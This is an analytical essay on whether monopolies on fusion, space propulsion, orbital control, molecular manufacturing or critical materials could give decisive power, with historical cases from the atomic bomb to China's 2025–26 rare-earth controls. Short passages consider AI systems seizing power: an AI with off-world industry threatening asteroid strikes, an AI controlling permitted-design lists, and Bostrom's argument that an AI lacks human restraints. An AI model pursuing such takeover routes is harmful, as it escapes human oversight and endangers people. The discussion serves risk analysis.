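Fusion on a more modest scale would be very useful, but people can already make electricity from sunlight, uranium and gas, which limits what the owner of a fusion monopoly can demand. Suppose a country uses 100 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, slightly less than the Netherlands. It could generate its own for $60 per megawatt-hour, while a foreign company can produce fusion power for $20. (The prices are invented.) If the company charges $50, a cutoff costs the country $10 per megawatt-hour, or $1 billion a year. If the company charges only its costs, a cutoff costs the country $4 billion a year. The Dutch economy produces more than $1 trillion a year, so even the larger loss would be about 0.4% of output. The company also has to trade profit against leverage, because the more it charges, the less its customers lose if it cuts them off.

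The calculation assumes that the country still has other power stations. If it has closed them, it could face years of blackouts while it builds new ones, and might agree to almost any demand to avoid them. A government could prevent this by keeping its old gas plants in working order.

What the company sells also matters. A reactor built in the customer's country stays there after a dispute, and its fuel is hard to withhold. The easiest fusion reaction uses deuterium and tritium, and designers intend reactors to make their own tritium from lithium, which many countries mine. The company could still refuse to supply spare parts and software updates, but the reactor might run for months or years without them.

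Fusion would give more power in a few special cases, such as the electricity bottleneck that Binder expects early in an industrial explosion. A very small, light reactor could also power ships, remote bases and spacecraft that cannot rely on solar panels or a gas pipeline.

### A powerful engine is a power station

A rocket moves forward by throwing material backward. If it expels m kilograms a second at speed v, its thrust is F = mv. The exhaust carries away energy at the rate ½mv². Substituting one into the other gives the power in the exhaust:

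P = ½Fv

A thrust of one meganewton (a million newtons) at an exhaust speed of 100 km/s therefore needs

P = ½ × 1,000,000 × 100,000 = 50 billion watts

or 50 gigawatts, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. The next table compares engines of equal thrust. The last column gives the mass that a spacecraft needs at departure for each tonne left after it has changed its speed by 20 km/s, enough for a fast trip between planets.

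| Engine | Exhaust speed | Power for one meganewton | Propellant used per second | Starting mass per tonne delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen rocket | 4.4 km/s | 2.2 gigawatts | 227 kg | 94 tonnes |
| Nuclear reactor heating hydrogen | 9 km/s | 4.5 gigawatts | 111 kg | 9 tonnes |
| Ion engine | 30 km/s | 15 gigawatts | 33 kg | 1.9 tonnes |
| Hypothetical fusion drive | 100 km/s | 50 gigawatts | 10 kg | 1.2 tonnes |

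Real ion engines produce less than a millionth of this thrust because no spacecraft carries a power supply close to 15 gigawatts. The Saturn V Moon rocket reached about 45 gigawatts, but only for two and a half minutes and by burning about 2,000 tonnes of propellant. A fusion drive would have to release about 500 times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical rocket does, and run for days or weeks.

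An operator with such a drive would therefore have solved most of the problem of building a compact power source. The reverse is less certain, because a power station can dump its waste heat into a river, while a spacecraft has to radiate it away. If a tenth of the drive's 50 gigawatts ended up as heat in the ship, it would need about 44,000 square metres of radiator panels running at 1,000 K, the size of six football pitches.

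The drive would also be a weapon, since a 1,000-tonne ship moving at 100 km/s has as much kinetic energy as 1.2 million tonnes of TNT. It would do little to make launches from the ground cheaper. One meganewton of thrust can lift about 100 tonnes against Earth's gravity, which chemical rockets do well enough, and people would not want a fusion exhaust near a town. Launch capacity (the mass an actor can place in orbit in a year) depends more on building many rockets and using each one many times.

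### Asteroids as weapons

A fusion drive could move asteroids. A rock one kilometre across has a mass of about 1.3 billion tonnes. A thrust of one meganewton for a month would change its speed by about two metres a second and use 26,000 tonnes of propellant. That would be enough to steer an asteroid from a near miss into a collision with Earth, or to deflect one on course to hit.

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, gave the classic warning about this dual use. They considered nuclear explosions beside an asteroid because they thought other methods were too weak or unlikely to be available soon. With two colleagues, they calculated that explosions totalling only 60 megatons could steer their best candidate, the asteroid 1991 OA, into Earth in 2070. They estimated that a 1.5-kilometre asteroid would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons and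 probably kill more than a billion people. Scaled down to a one-kilometre asteroid, the impact energy is about 30,000 megatons, or 500 times that of the explosions.

Of the roughly 100 large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough to be turned into a weapon. But Sagan and Ostro expected a full survey to find about 2,000, after which an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one. They supported the survey but wanted to delay work on deflection until someone found an asteroid on course for Earth. The chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next century was one in a few thousand, and there would probably be decades of warning. They thought deliberate misuse was more likely, though they could not estimate how likely. NASA has since tested deflection, and in 2022 its DART spacecraft changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing into it.

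Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for charitable donors, argues that almost nobody would want an asteroid weapon. An asteroid large enough to threaten a country could also damage the attacker's own territory. It can be used only once, astronomers can see it coming, and it takes weeks or months to arrive, by which time the conflict may have changed completely. RAND analysts quoted by Founders Pledge found that an attacker who waited a month or two could usually find a smaller asteroid with the effect of a nuclear weapon. But the attack would then take months, and any country able to carry it out could build nuclear weapons much more cheaply.

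The defender also has an easier task than the attacker, according to Founders Pledge, because the attacker has to hit Earth while the defender can push the asteroid anywhere else. The size of this advantage depends on the warning time. If an asteroid is heading for the centre of Earth, the defender has to shift its path by about 6,400 km to reach Earth's edge. Ignoring gravity, this takes a change in speed of about 2 cm/s ten years ahead, 20 cm/s one year ahead and 2.5 m/s one month ahead. Sagan and Ostro warned that a single push of more than about 1 m/s would break the asteroid up, so a defender with only a month would have to use many smaller pushes.

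More importantly, this defence assumes that the defender has a similar engine. If one operator had the only drive that could move large asteroids, no one else could push the asteroid back. Others would have to rely on seeing the attack early and threatening the operator's factories, launch sites and leaders. That threat should deter people who live on Earth, but it would be much weaker against an AI system that controlled self-sufficient industry elsewhere in the solar system, since neither the impact nor the retaliation would reach it. Founders Pledge accepts that the danger could rise once there are space settlements, including ones run by AI, but expects such an advanced civilisation to have better weapons, such as powerful lasers.

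### Control of orbit

A more direct way to gain power over Earth would be to control access to space. Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to American air force officers, is the best-known advocate of this idea. *Critical astropolitics* (Havercroft and Duvall) quotes his 2002 maxim, which begins "Who controls low-earth orbit controls near-Earth space" and ends with control of humanity's destiny. Dolman compares low orbit to the straits that merchant ships must pass through. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) explains that he wanted the United States to leave the treaties that restrict its activities in space, put lasers and other weapons in orbit, and act as a gatekeeper, letting other countries through for trade.

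Dolman (2012) later argued in *New Frontiers, Old Realities* that the first country to do this would be hard to dislodge. A rival would need years and at least hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up, and the leader could destroy its early attempts. He worried about an unknown "Technology X" that would let a hostile state place many weapons in orbit quickly and cheaply. A sudden AI-assisted advance in launch technology would fit that description.

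However, a weapon orbiting 500 km up circles Earth in about an hour and a half and is within range of any one spot for only a few minutes at a time. If each satellite could hit targets up to 1,000 km from the point beneath it, the leader would need at least 160 to have one within range of every place at all times. If a rival launches 20 rockets at once from the same site and each satellite can stop only one, the leader needs at least 20 satellites within range, or 3,200 in total. Every extra rocket requires another 160 satellites, so the system makes economic sense only if a satellite costs less than 1/160th as much as the rocket it stops. Lasers that could fire many times would improve this ratio, and a large increase in launch capacity would too. Launch capacity might therefore matter more for control of Earth than an engine for travelling between planets.

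Dolman admits that the cost would be immense, and that orbital weapons can punish a country but not occupy it. He also points out that American satellites have no defence against missiles fired from the ground. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, it used a common type of medium-range missile. Dolman proposes putting anti-missile weapons in orbit first, but those weapons would be satellites too, and rivals could attack them while the system was incomplete.

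Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who wrote *Dark Skies* (2020), agrees that weapons in orbit could produce a world government but thinks it would be a catastrophe. According to McKenna, he expects it to lead to a global hierarchy that tends towards totalitarian rule, helped by much better surveillance. He also expects rivals to attack such a system or build their own. He would rather strengthen the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming territory in space, and have an international consortium handle asteroid deflection. McKenna doubts that this would work, because no agreement could guarantee that a member would not seize the technology in a crisis.

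Deudney classes ballistic missiles as space weapons because they travel through space. Air University's review of his book *Dark Skies* calls that definition contentious. By his definition, several countries have had space weapons that could destroy others since the Cold War, yet none has come to rule the world. An operator would probably need a monopoly on such weapons to do so.

In *Astroimpolitic*, the military lawyer Burris (2013) objects that Dolman ignores nuclear deterrence. Space is also easy to watch with the right sensors, so other countries would probably notice a build-up. *An Inflection Point for Space* (Issues in Science and Technology), another review of Deudney's book, points out that no country's space command has explained how it would stop its competitors from taking countermeasures. The simplest countermeasure would be to attack the launch pads, fuel plants and control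 stations on the ground, which stay in known places. The host government could seize them without fighting.

### Factories that build with molecules

Atomically precise manufacturing is the proposed materials technology that would give its owner the most power. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his proposal, a tiny machine presses a reactive molecule against a chosen place on the object being built until a chemical bond forms. Many such machines would work in parallel to make small parts, which larger machines would assemble. The products could be very strong and light, and might include computers, solar panels, engines and more factories.

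Most of the power would come from copying. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make an ounce or so of material. But a one-kilogram factory that could copy itself every day would become a million tonnes of factories in 30 days:

1 kg × 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion kg

The need for energy would slow this down. On the last day, the factories would have to make more than 500,000 tonnes of new machinery. If each kilogram took about as much electricity as smelting a kilogram of aluminium (some 50 million joules), the factories would need about 310 gigawatts, or almost a tenth of the world's average electricity output. The owner would also need raw materials, land and a way to remove the heat. A government that noticed the electricity demand could intervene before the last few doublings, which produce most of the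 factories.

Drexler feared that a state with this technology and advanced AI could rapidly build a huge arsenal and would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers. MacAskill also lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder in 2002, had two main worries about monopoly. A country that got the technology first might gain overwhelming military power, and a company that owned it might keep prices far above costs, leaving poor people without goods that cost almost nothing to make. The Center expected an unstable arms race if several countries got the technology at about the same time.

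Phoenix and Treder proposed distributing small factories with built-in limits on what they could make. This would prevent people from printing weapons at home, but whoever set the limits would gain great power. They could block one customer's medicines or machine parts while leaving everyone else's factories running. An AI system that gained control of the list of permitted designs would have the same power, even if it owned no factories.

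### The dispute over whether it can work

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. His "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there isn't room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would bond to the fingers and could not be released.

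Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react by ordinary chemistry. The ribosome already does something similar in cells, where it builds proteins by joining small molecules in an order set by genetic instructions.

In his 2003 exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley responded to the comparison with cells by saying that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what chemistry would replace that of living things if Drexler's machines worked without water. Drexler answered that machines could guide molecules together in a vacuum, and referred to the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Smalley insisted that pushing molecules together is not enough to make them react in the desired way.

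Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, because ribosomes prove that a molecular machine can build complex things without them. But ribosomes build only a narrow class of soft materials, and Drexler had no experiment showing that a machine could build a wide range of hard ones. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council similarly concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, and it called for experiments.

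Scientists can make some structures with atomic precision. In 1989, IBM researchers used a microscope tip to spell their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and other groups have since placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental transistors. Chemists can design strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes. These methods are slow or limited to a few materials, and no published experiment has produced a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone one that copies itself. AI could help by simulating reactions and designing tool tips, but somebody would still have to build the first machines and find out why they failed.

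### Ordinary bottleneck materials

Most materials that delay important projects are much less exotic. One example is the superconducting tape that several fusion companies use in their magnets, which carries very large currents without resistance and allows stronger magnetic fields than older superconductors. For a given design, the fusion power from each cubic metre of hot fuel rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. In 2021 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large magnet containing 267 km of tape at a field of 20 tesla.

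A company that controlled all the superconducting tape could delay its competitors' reactors, but the competitors would have alternatives. A builder using older magnets with half the field could get the same output from 16 times the volume of fuel. If that reactor proved too expensive, the builder could try laser fusion, which doesn't need such magnets, and its customers could buy solar panels. Physicists published the tape's basic chemistry in 1987. Coating kilometres of it with a thin, nearly perfect crystal is harder, but firms in several countries can do it.

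Some materials are hard to copy even for a rival who has a sample. The best jet engines use turbine blades made from a single crystal of nickel alloy. An engineer can measure a blade's shape and analyse its composition without learning exactly how the maker cast, cooled and coated it. China spent decades trying to match Western and Russian jet engines even though it had many to study. A material designed by AI could be just as hard to copy. The resulting lead could last many years, but it could still give its owner little leverage if rivals could manage with a slightly worse material.

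### Substitutes, copying and selective denial

Leverage requires that customers lack substitutes, that others can copy the technology only slowly, and that its owner can refuse one customer while supplying the rest. Otherwise, a cutoff would hit every customer and unite them against the owner.

| Technology | Best substitute | How quickly rivals could copy it | How easily the owner could refuse one customer |
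|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fusion | Solar, fission and gas | Years, since each design needs a test plant | Easily for power sent by cable; hard for reactors already sold |
| Cheap launches | Older and more expensive rockets | Years, since rivals have to build and fly rockets | Easily, because the owner handles every payload |
| A fusion drive | Slow spacecraft; nothing for moving the heaviest loads quickly | Probably many years | Easily if the owner operates every ship |
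| Molecular factories | Ordinary factories for most goods | Very quickly once a rival has one without limits; otherwise unknown | Easily while the built-in limits hold |
| Superconducting tape | Older magnets or other kinds of power | Already made by several firms | Hard, because customers can resell it |

Among existing technologies, space launch is the best suited to selective denial. A launch company receives each satellite before it flies, knows who owns it and can refuse to launch it. But losing access to new launches would not immediately harm most countries, because their existing satellites would keep working for years. Refusal would do the most harm during a race to build something in space, when a two-year delay could decide who built it first.

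A monopoly on molecular factories would give much more power while it lasted, but it might end suddenly. A rival who obtained one factory without the built-in limits could use it to make a second, and after 20 more doublings would have about two million.

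## Historical cases of technology and supply monopolies

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Chile supplied most of the world's nitrate before the First World War. Arab governments cut their oil exports in 1973. In 2010 and again in 2025, China restricted its exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and jet engines. The American, Chilean and Arab monopolies ended without giving their holders lasting control over other countries, while China's is still effective.

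### The American nuclear monopoly

The Manhattan Project, a wartime crash programme, created the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. It cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, more than any other country could spare. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, tried to prolong the monopoly by controlling the raw material. In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust, which began buying rights to uranium and thorium ore, partly to deny the ore to the Soviet Union, according to the Nuclear Museum. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. Belgium, whose Congo colony had the richest known uranium mine, granted the Trust exclusive rights.

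Groves set out the results in a secret letter of December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*:

| Uranium | Share controlled by the Trust's countries | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already mining it | 97% | Not given |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, at any cost | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

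The 97% figure covered only countries that were already producing. Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The Soviet government did disregard them, sending prisoners and conscripted workers into mines in Central Asia and eastern Europe. Soviet teams had also found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, and Groves assumed in his letter that 100 tons was the smallest practicable stock for an atomic project. He conceded that complete control of the world's ore was impossible. According to State Department minutes from the same period, he also warned that governments had begun to nationalise their uranium.

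American officials disagreed about how long the lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior scientists overseeing the project, warned in 1944 that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves spoke of as many as 20 years. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and repeated this estimate in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

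Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed four years to mine enough uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. If spies stole an AI company's plans for a new engine, the company might likewise stay ahead until its rivals had built the factories to produce it.

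The American monopoly on the atomic bomb won few diplomatic concessions. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more accommodating, but his Soviet counterpart joked about it and gave up little. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have discouraged it from going further, though nobody can show that it had planned to.

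The most ambitious American attempt to use its atomic monopoly was a conditional offer to give it up. In March 1946 a panel working for Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and led by David Lilienthal, a public-utility chief, proposed that an international authority should own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not police national nuclear programmes, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes and the inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. If the authority alone could operate such plants, finding any other plant would prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would gain only a short lead, and other governments could respond with the plants on theirs.

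Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy their bombs first. Each side asked the other to accept a period of weakness. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory and halt its programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

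Under pimpale's definition, a treaty with strong punishments can amount to a decisive strategic advantage. The Baruch Plan would have given the international authority such an advantage, but the American nuclear monopoly was not enough to make the Soviet Union agree to the plan.

Some people wanted to use force to stop other countries from acquiring atomic weapons. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country with which it was not firmly allied. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. President Truman rejected preventive war. In 1950, after the US monopoly had ended, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for publicly discussing bombing Soviet atomic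 sites.

### Did the United States decline to rule the world?

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the United States may have had a decisive advantage during its nuclear monopoly and for some time afterwards, or may have been in a position to gain one. He adds that it could in theory have used the advantage to create a single world power. If so, the case would show that people can hold such power and choose not to use it.

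The small size of the US arsenal counts against the stronger version of this claim. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 in mid-1947. None was ready for use, since each took a team of 39 about two days to assemble. Only a few dozen aircraft could carry one. The Nagasaki bomb killed about 70,000 people. At that rate, 13 bombs would have killed about 900,000. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost some 27 million people.

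American officers reached a similar conclusion about a much larger attack. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe.

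The United States could have kept its monopoly without conquering the Soviet Union, however, by repeatedly destroying the reactors and plants where the Soviet bomb was being made. But American planners didn't know where most of these sites were, and relied partly on aerial photographs that the German air force had taken during the war. Better surveillance, which advanced AI might provide, would remove that obstacle.

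The weaker version of Bostrom's claim is more plausible. The United States had about 170 bombs by mid-1949 and about 1,200 in 1953, when the Soviet Union had roughly 120. An all-out effort from 1945 might have produced a large arsenal before the Soviet Union had any bombs. The United States therefore declined to build a decisive advantage, and its military superiority probably peaked after its monopoly had ended.

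Bostrom also gives reasons why people might not use such an advantage. A government may decide that world domination isn't worth a large risk of disaster, and it needs many people to cooperate. Truman had to consider allies, voters and Congress, and he saw the bomb as a weapon for killing women and children. Bostrom argues that an AI system acting on its own goals could lack all these restraints. The case therefore gives some reassurance about governments that hold power through AI, but almost none about AI systems that hold power themselves.

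### Chilean nitrate and synthetic ammonia

Chile won its monopoly on natural sodium nitrate, used as fertilizer and to make explosives, in the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879. The only large natural deposits were in the Atacama Desert, and Bolivia and Peru owned much of the land containing them until Chile conquered it.

Successive Chilean governments used the monopoly to raise money, and an export tax supplied about half of public revenue in the decades before the First World War. Producers, many of them British-owned, repeatedly formed cartels to limit output and raise prices, but the cartels kept breaking up. Chile made no serious attempt to dictate its customers' policies. By Hirschman's test it was poorly placed to do so, since a long halt in exports would have bankrupted its government before it starved Europe.

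Buyers saw the danger early. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the nitrate beds would run out and that wheat-eating countries would go hungry unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air. Air is about 78% nitrogen, but its atoms are bound tightly in pairs that plants cannot use. The reaction that solved the problem is simple to write down:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber made a small amount of ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in his laboratory, using high pressure, heat and a metal catalyst. His catalyst, osmium, was too rare for industrial use, so BASF tested about 2,500 substances before settling on a cheap one based on iron. BASF's engineer, Carl Bosch, then found that his steel reactors burst after a few days because hot hydrogen was removing the carbon that gave the steel its strength. He lined the steel shell with soft iron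 and drilled small holes in the shell to let the hydrogen escape. BASF opened the first factory in 1913.

During the war, a British blockade stopped nitrate shipments from Chile to Germany. It was meant to exploit Germany's dependence on nitrate, but it led to a much larger industry making the substitute. The German government paid for more ammonia factories and for plants that turned the ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. Without them, Germany would probably have run short of ammunition within a year or two.

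BASF's monopoly on working large-scale ammonia plants lasted less than ten years, even though its process was hard to copy. American engineers had access to the German patents, but the plant they built in Alabama in 1918 never worked properly. Germany's defeat in the First World War shortened the monopoly. French troops occupied the area around BASF's first ammonia factory, and the company agreed to share its methods with France. British inspectors examined the same factory in 1919, and a British plant began production in 1924. By then French and Italian inventors had developed their own versions of the process.

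Chile's monopoly took longer to collapse. Chile provided more than half of the nitrogen the world bought for farming and industry before the war, but only a small fraction by the mid-1930s. The Depression arrived as the substitute was taking over, and Chile's exports fell by more than 80% between 1929 and 1932. The monopoly had lasted about 40 years because Chile's desert was the only good source of nitrate, and it ended without anyone finding a comparable natural deposit elsewhere.

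### The oil embargo of 1973

Arab oil producers became powerful in the early 1970s because American output had peaked and no other producers had spare capacity. On 17 October 1973, eleven days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by 5% a month until Israel withdrew from the territory it had occupied in 1967. Saudi Arabia and others then stopped all oil shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they regarded as supporters of Israel. In November the producers increased the cut to 25% of their September output.

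At the worst point, in December, the world outside the communist countries had about 9% less oil than before. The producers' official price rose from $3.01 a barrel in early October to $11.65 on 1 January.

In Hirschman's theory, a seller that cuts off supply accepts a small loss to impose a larger one. In this cutoff, a producer that sold 25% less oil at 3.9 times the price would instead take in about 2.9 times as much money, which made the threat to continue credible. But the money did not depend on any change in Israeli policy, so once prices were high the producers had less reason to hold out for their political demands.

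The oil producers won some concessions. The nine members of the European Community called in November for Israel to end its occupation, and Japan issued a similar statement two weeks later. The producers treated both better in return. The United States worked harder to arrange partial Israeli withdrawals from Egyptian and Syrian territory, which might have happened anyway because the war had left the armies entangled. The producers lifted the embargo against the United States in March 1974, although Israel had not returned to its 1967 borders.

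The 1973 Arab oil embargo failed to single out its targets. Oil is much the same wherever it comes from, so the international companies sent Arab oil to permitted buyers and redirected other oil to the United States and the Netherlands, which spread the shortage widely. American price controls did much to cause the queues at petrol stations. The producers also faced a risk of military force. In December 1973, British intelligence thought the United States might seize oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the embargo continued.

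Oil buyers spent the decade after 1973 reducing their dependence on the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, and its members agreed to hold and share emergency stocks. France decided to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States set fuel-economy standards for cars, and oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC produced more than half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third in 1985, and prices collapsed in 1986. The producers had enjoyed high income for about twelve years. During that time they also took ownership of their oil from Western companies, and they kept it after prices fell.

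### The first rare-earth cutoff

China's hold on rare earths depends more on processing than on mining. The ores occur in many countries, but separating 17 chemically similar metals is difficult and polluting, and China did it cheaply for decades while competitors closed. By 2010 China controlled more than 90% of world supply, and *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* finds that buyers had done little to diversify.

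In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its coastguard vessels near islands claimed by both countries. Traders soon reported that Chinese ports were holding up rare-earth shipments to Japan. China denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain within days, but China had also detained four Japanese citizens and broken off high-level contacts, so nobody can tell how much the rare-earth delays contributed to his release. Japan did not give up its claim to the islands, and its government bought three of them from a private owner two years later.

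Prices rose more than tenfold for some of the metals in 2011 and then fell sharply. Gholz, a political scientist writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the episode did little lasting damage because other suppliers could expand, the Chinese government had trouble enforcing its rules and firms adjusted quickly. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat it as a case where sanctions had the best chance of working, because China dominated the market and Japan appeared highly vulnerable. Japan still avoided most of the harm.

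Manufacturers learned to put dysprosium, a metal that helps magnets withstand heat, only on the surface of a magnet. Eiki Tagami says in a Brookings Institution interview (Solís and Tagami) that such methods, together with new suppliers in Australia and the United States, reduced Japan's reliance on Chinese rare earths from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020. This large reduction took eleven years and still left China supplying more than half of Japan's rare earths.

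### The second cutoff and the truce of 2025

China was still dominant when the next dispute came. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The trade economist Simon Evenett puts China's share of magnet manufacturing at 93% in *Divide and Rule?* (2026). In 2025 China also produced 99% of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in chips, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

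In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets. Suzuki stopped making one car model in Japan, and Indian carmakers cut production.

The two governments reached a temporary truce, but in October China announced much broader rules. Foreign companies would need its permission to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if the makers had used Chinese technology. China copied this kind of rule from the United States, which had long used it against Chinese chip buyers, as the Washington research organisation CSIS points out in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025). To keep its leverage, a supplier must also delay the development of substitutes,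 and China was now trying to do this by restricting exports of mining, refining and magnet-making technology.

Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a one-year truce. China suspended the October rules and promised general licences for rare earths. The United States dropped the new tariff and kept some existing ones on hold (Fortune, 2025). It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (DLA Piper, *US trade deal with China update*, 2025).

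China won more than it had in 2010, but most of what it won was relief from recent American measures. The ownership rule was only a month old, and the 100% tariff was a response to the controls that China suspended. The United States did not change its alliances or its policy on Taiwan. The outcome resembles a draw between two countries that could seriously harm each other, since earlier in 2025 the United States had halted sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts to China for several weeks.

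China's second attempt to restrict rare earth exports, in 2025, was stronger than its first. The alleged 2010 embargo was informal and some shipments got through, whereas in 2025 officials examined licence applications that named the final user. Most of the new mines opened since 2010 produced light rare earths, which left China with firmer control over heavy ones such as dysprosium. China also asked for things that an American president could grant quickly.

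A Carnegie Endowment (2025) comparison with the 1973 oil embargo adds that oil exporters controlled only supply, while China also controls processing, and argues that stockpiles cannot solve the problem. The claim about stockpiles seems too strong for materials that buyers need in small amounts. In the eight months before the controls, China sold the United States 333 tons of yttrium, which protects engine parts from heat. At that rate, a year's supply would be about 500 tons, which would fit in about 20 shipping containers. Buyers would still need new refineries, but a stockpile can keep factories running during construction.

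### Where the controls stand in late 2026

The truce did not restore normal trade with the United States. Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. China's total magnet exports were about a quarter above average, but its magnet exports to the United States were 9% below average, and American imports of mixed and alloyed rare-earth metals were 60% below. The European Union received record amounts of several metals. China could favour some customers over others, which the Arab producers had largely failed to do.

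Evenett finds that no yttrium reached the United States in those six months, while CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports 20 tons in February 2026 alone. His data on metals exclude oxides and other compounds, which probably explains the difference. He also warns that low shipments may reflect weak demand as well as Chinese policy. According to a later CSIS analysis reported by Newsroom America (2026), American rare-earth imports were nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions.

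The two also disagree about Japan. CSIS says that China used export restrictions against Japan in 2026 to discourage support for Taiwan. Evenett finds that Japan's magnet imports were 50% above average up to April, and sees no sign of a cutoff. China may have tightened the restrictions later, or limited particular firms and materials without reducing Japan's total magnet imports.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met again. Washington had claimed in 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) notes that the American summary of this summit left the claim out. China then renewed its suspensions in November for two months instead of another year. As of 26 November, the position was as follows:

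| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rules covering more rare earths, foreign-made goods and technology | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

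Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the American tariff truce also expires on 10 January. In November 2026 the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and tightened its rules on China's use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. It restricted the technology China most wanted despite its fear of losing rare earths.

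American efforts to find substitutes have been expensive and slow. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in government commitments, including a $400 million stake in the mining company MP Materials and a guaranteed minimum price for its output. The United States produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, its most in decades, but this met only a third of its needs, and 71% of its imports came from China. CSIS writes that the controls have "backfired" by driving so many countries to cooperate. It also expects a complete alternative supply chain to take years, so China has leverage for now, though it faces a growing number of future competitors.

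### What four cases cannot tell

These histories show how leverage works and fails. A supplier can profit from cutting off supply, traders can reroute a standard commodity around an embargo, and a rival that steals a design still has to build factories.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often a monopoly leads to lasting power. Suppose four monopolies had been chosen at random and none had led to it. If the true chance were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 53%. Even a chance of one in two would therefore be hard to rule out.

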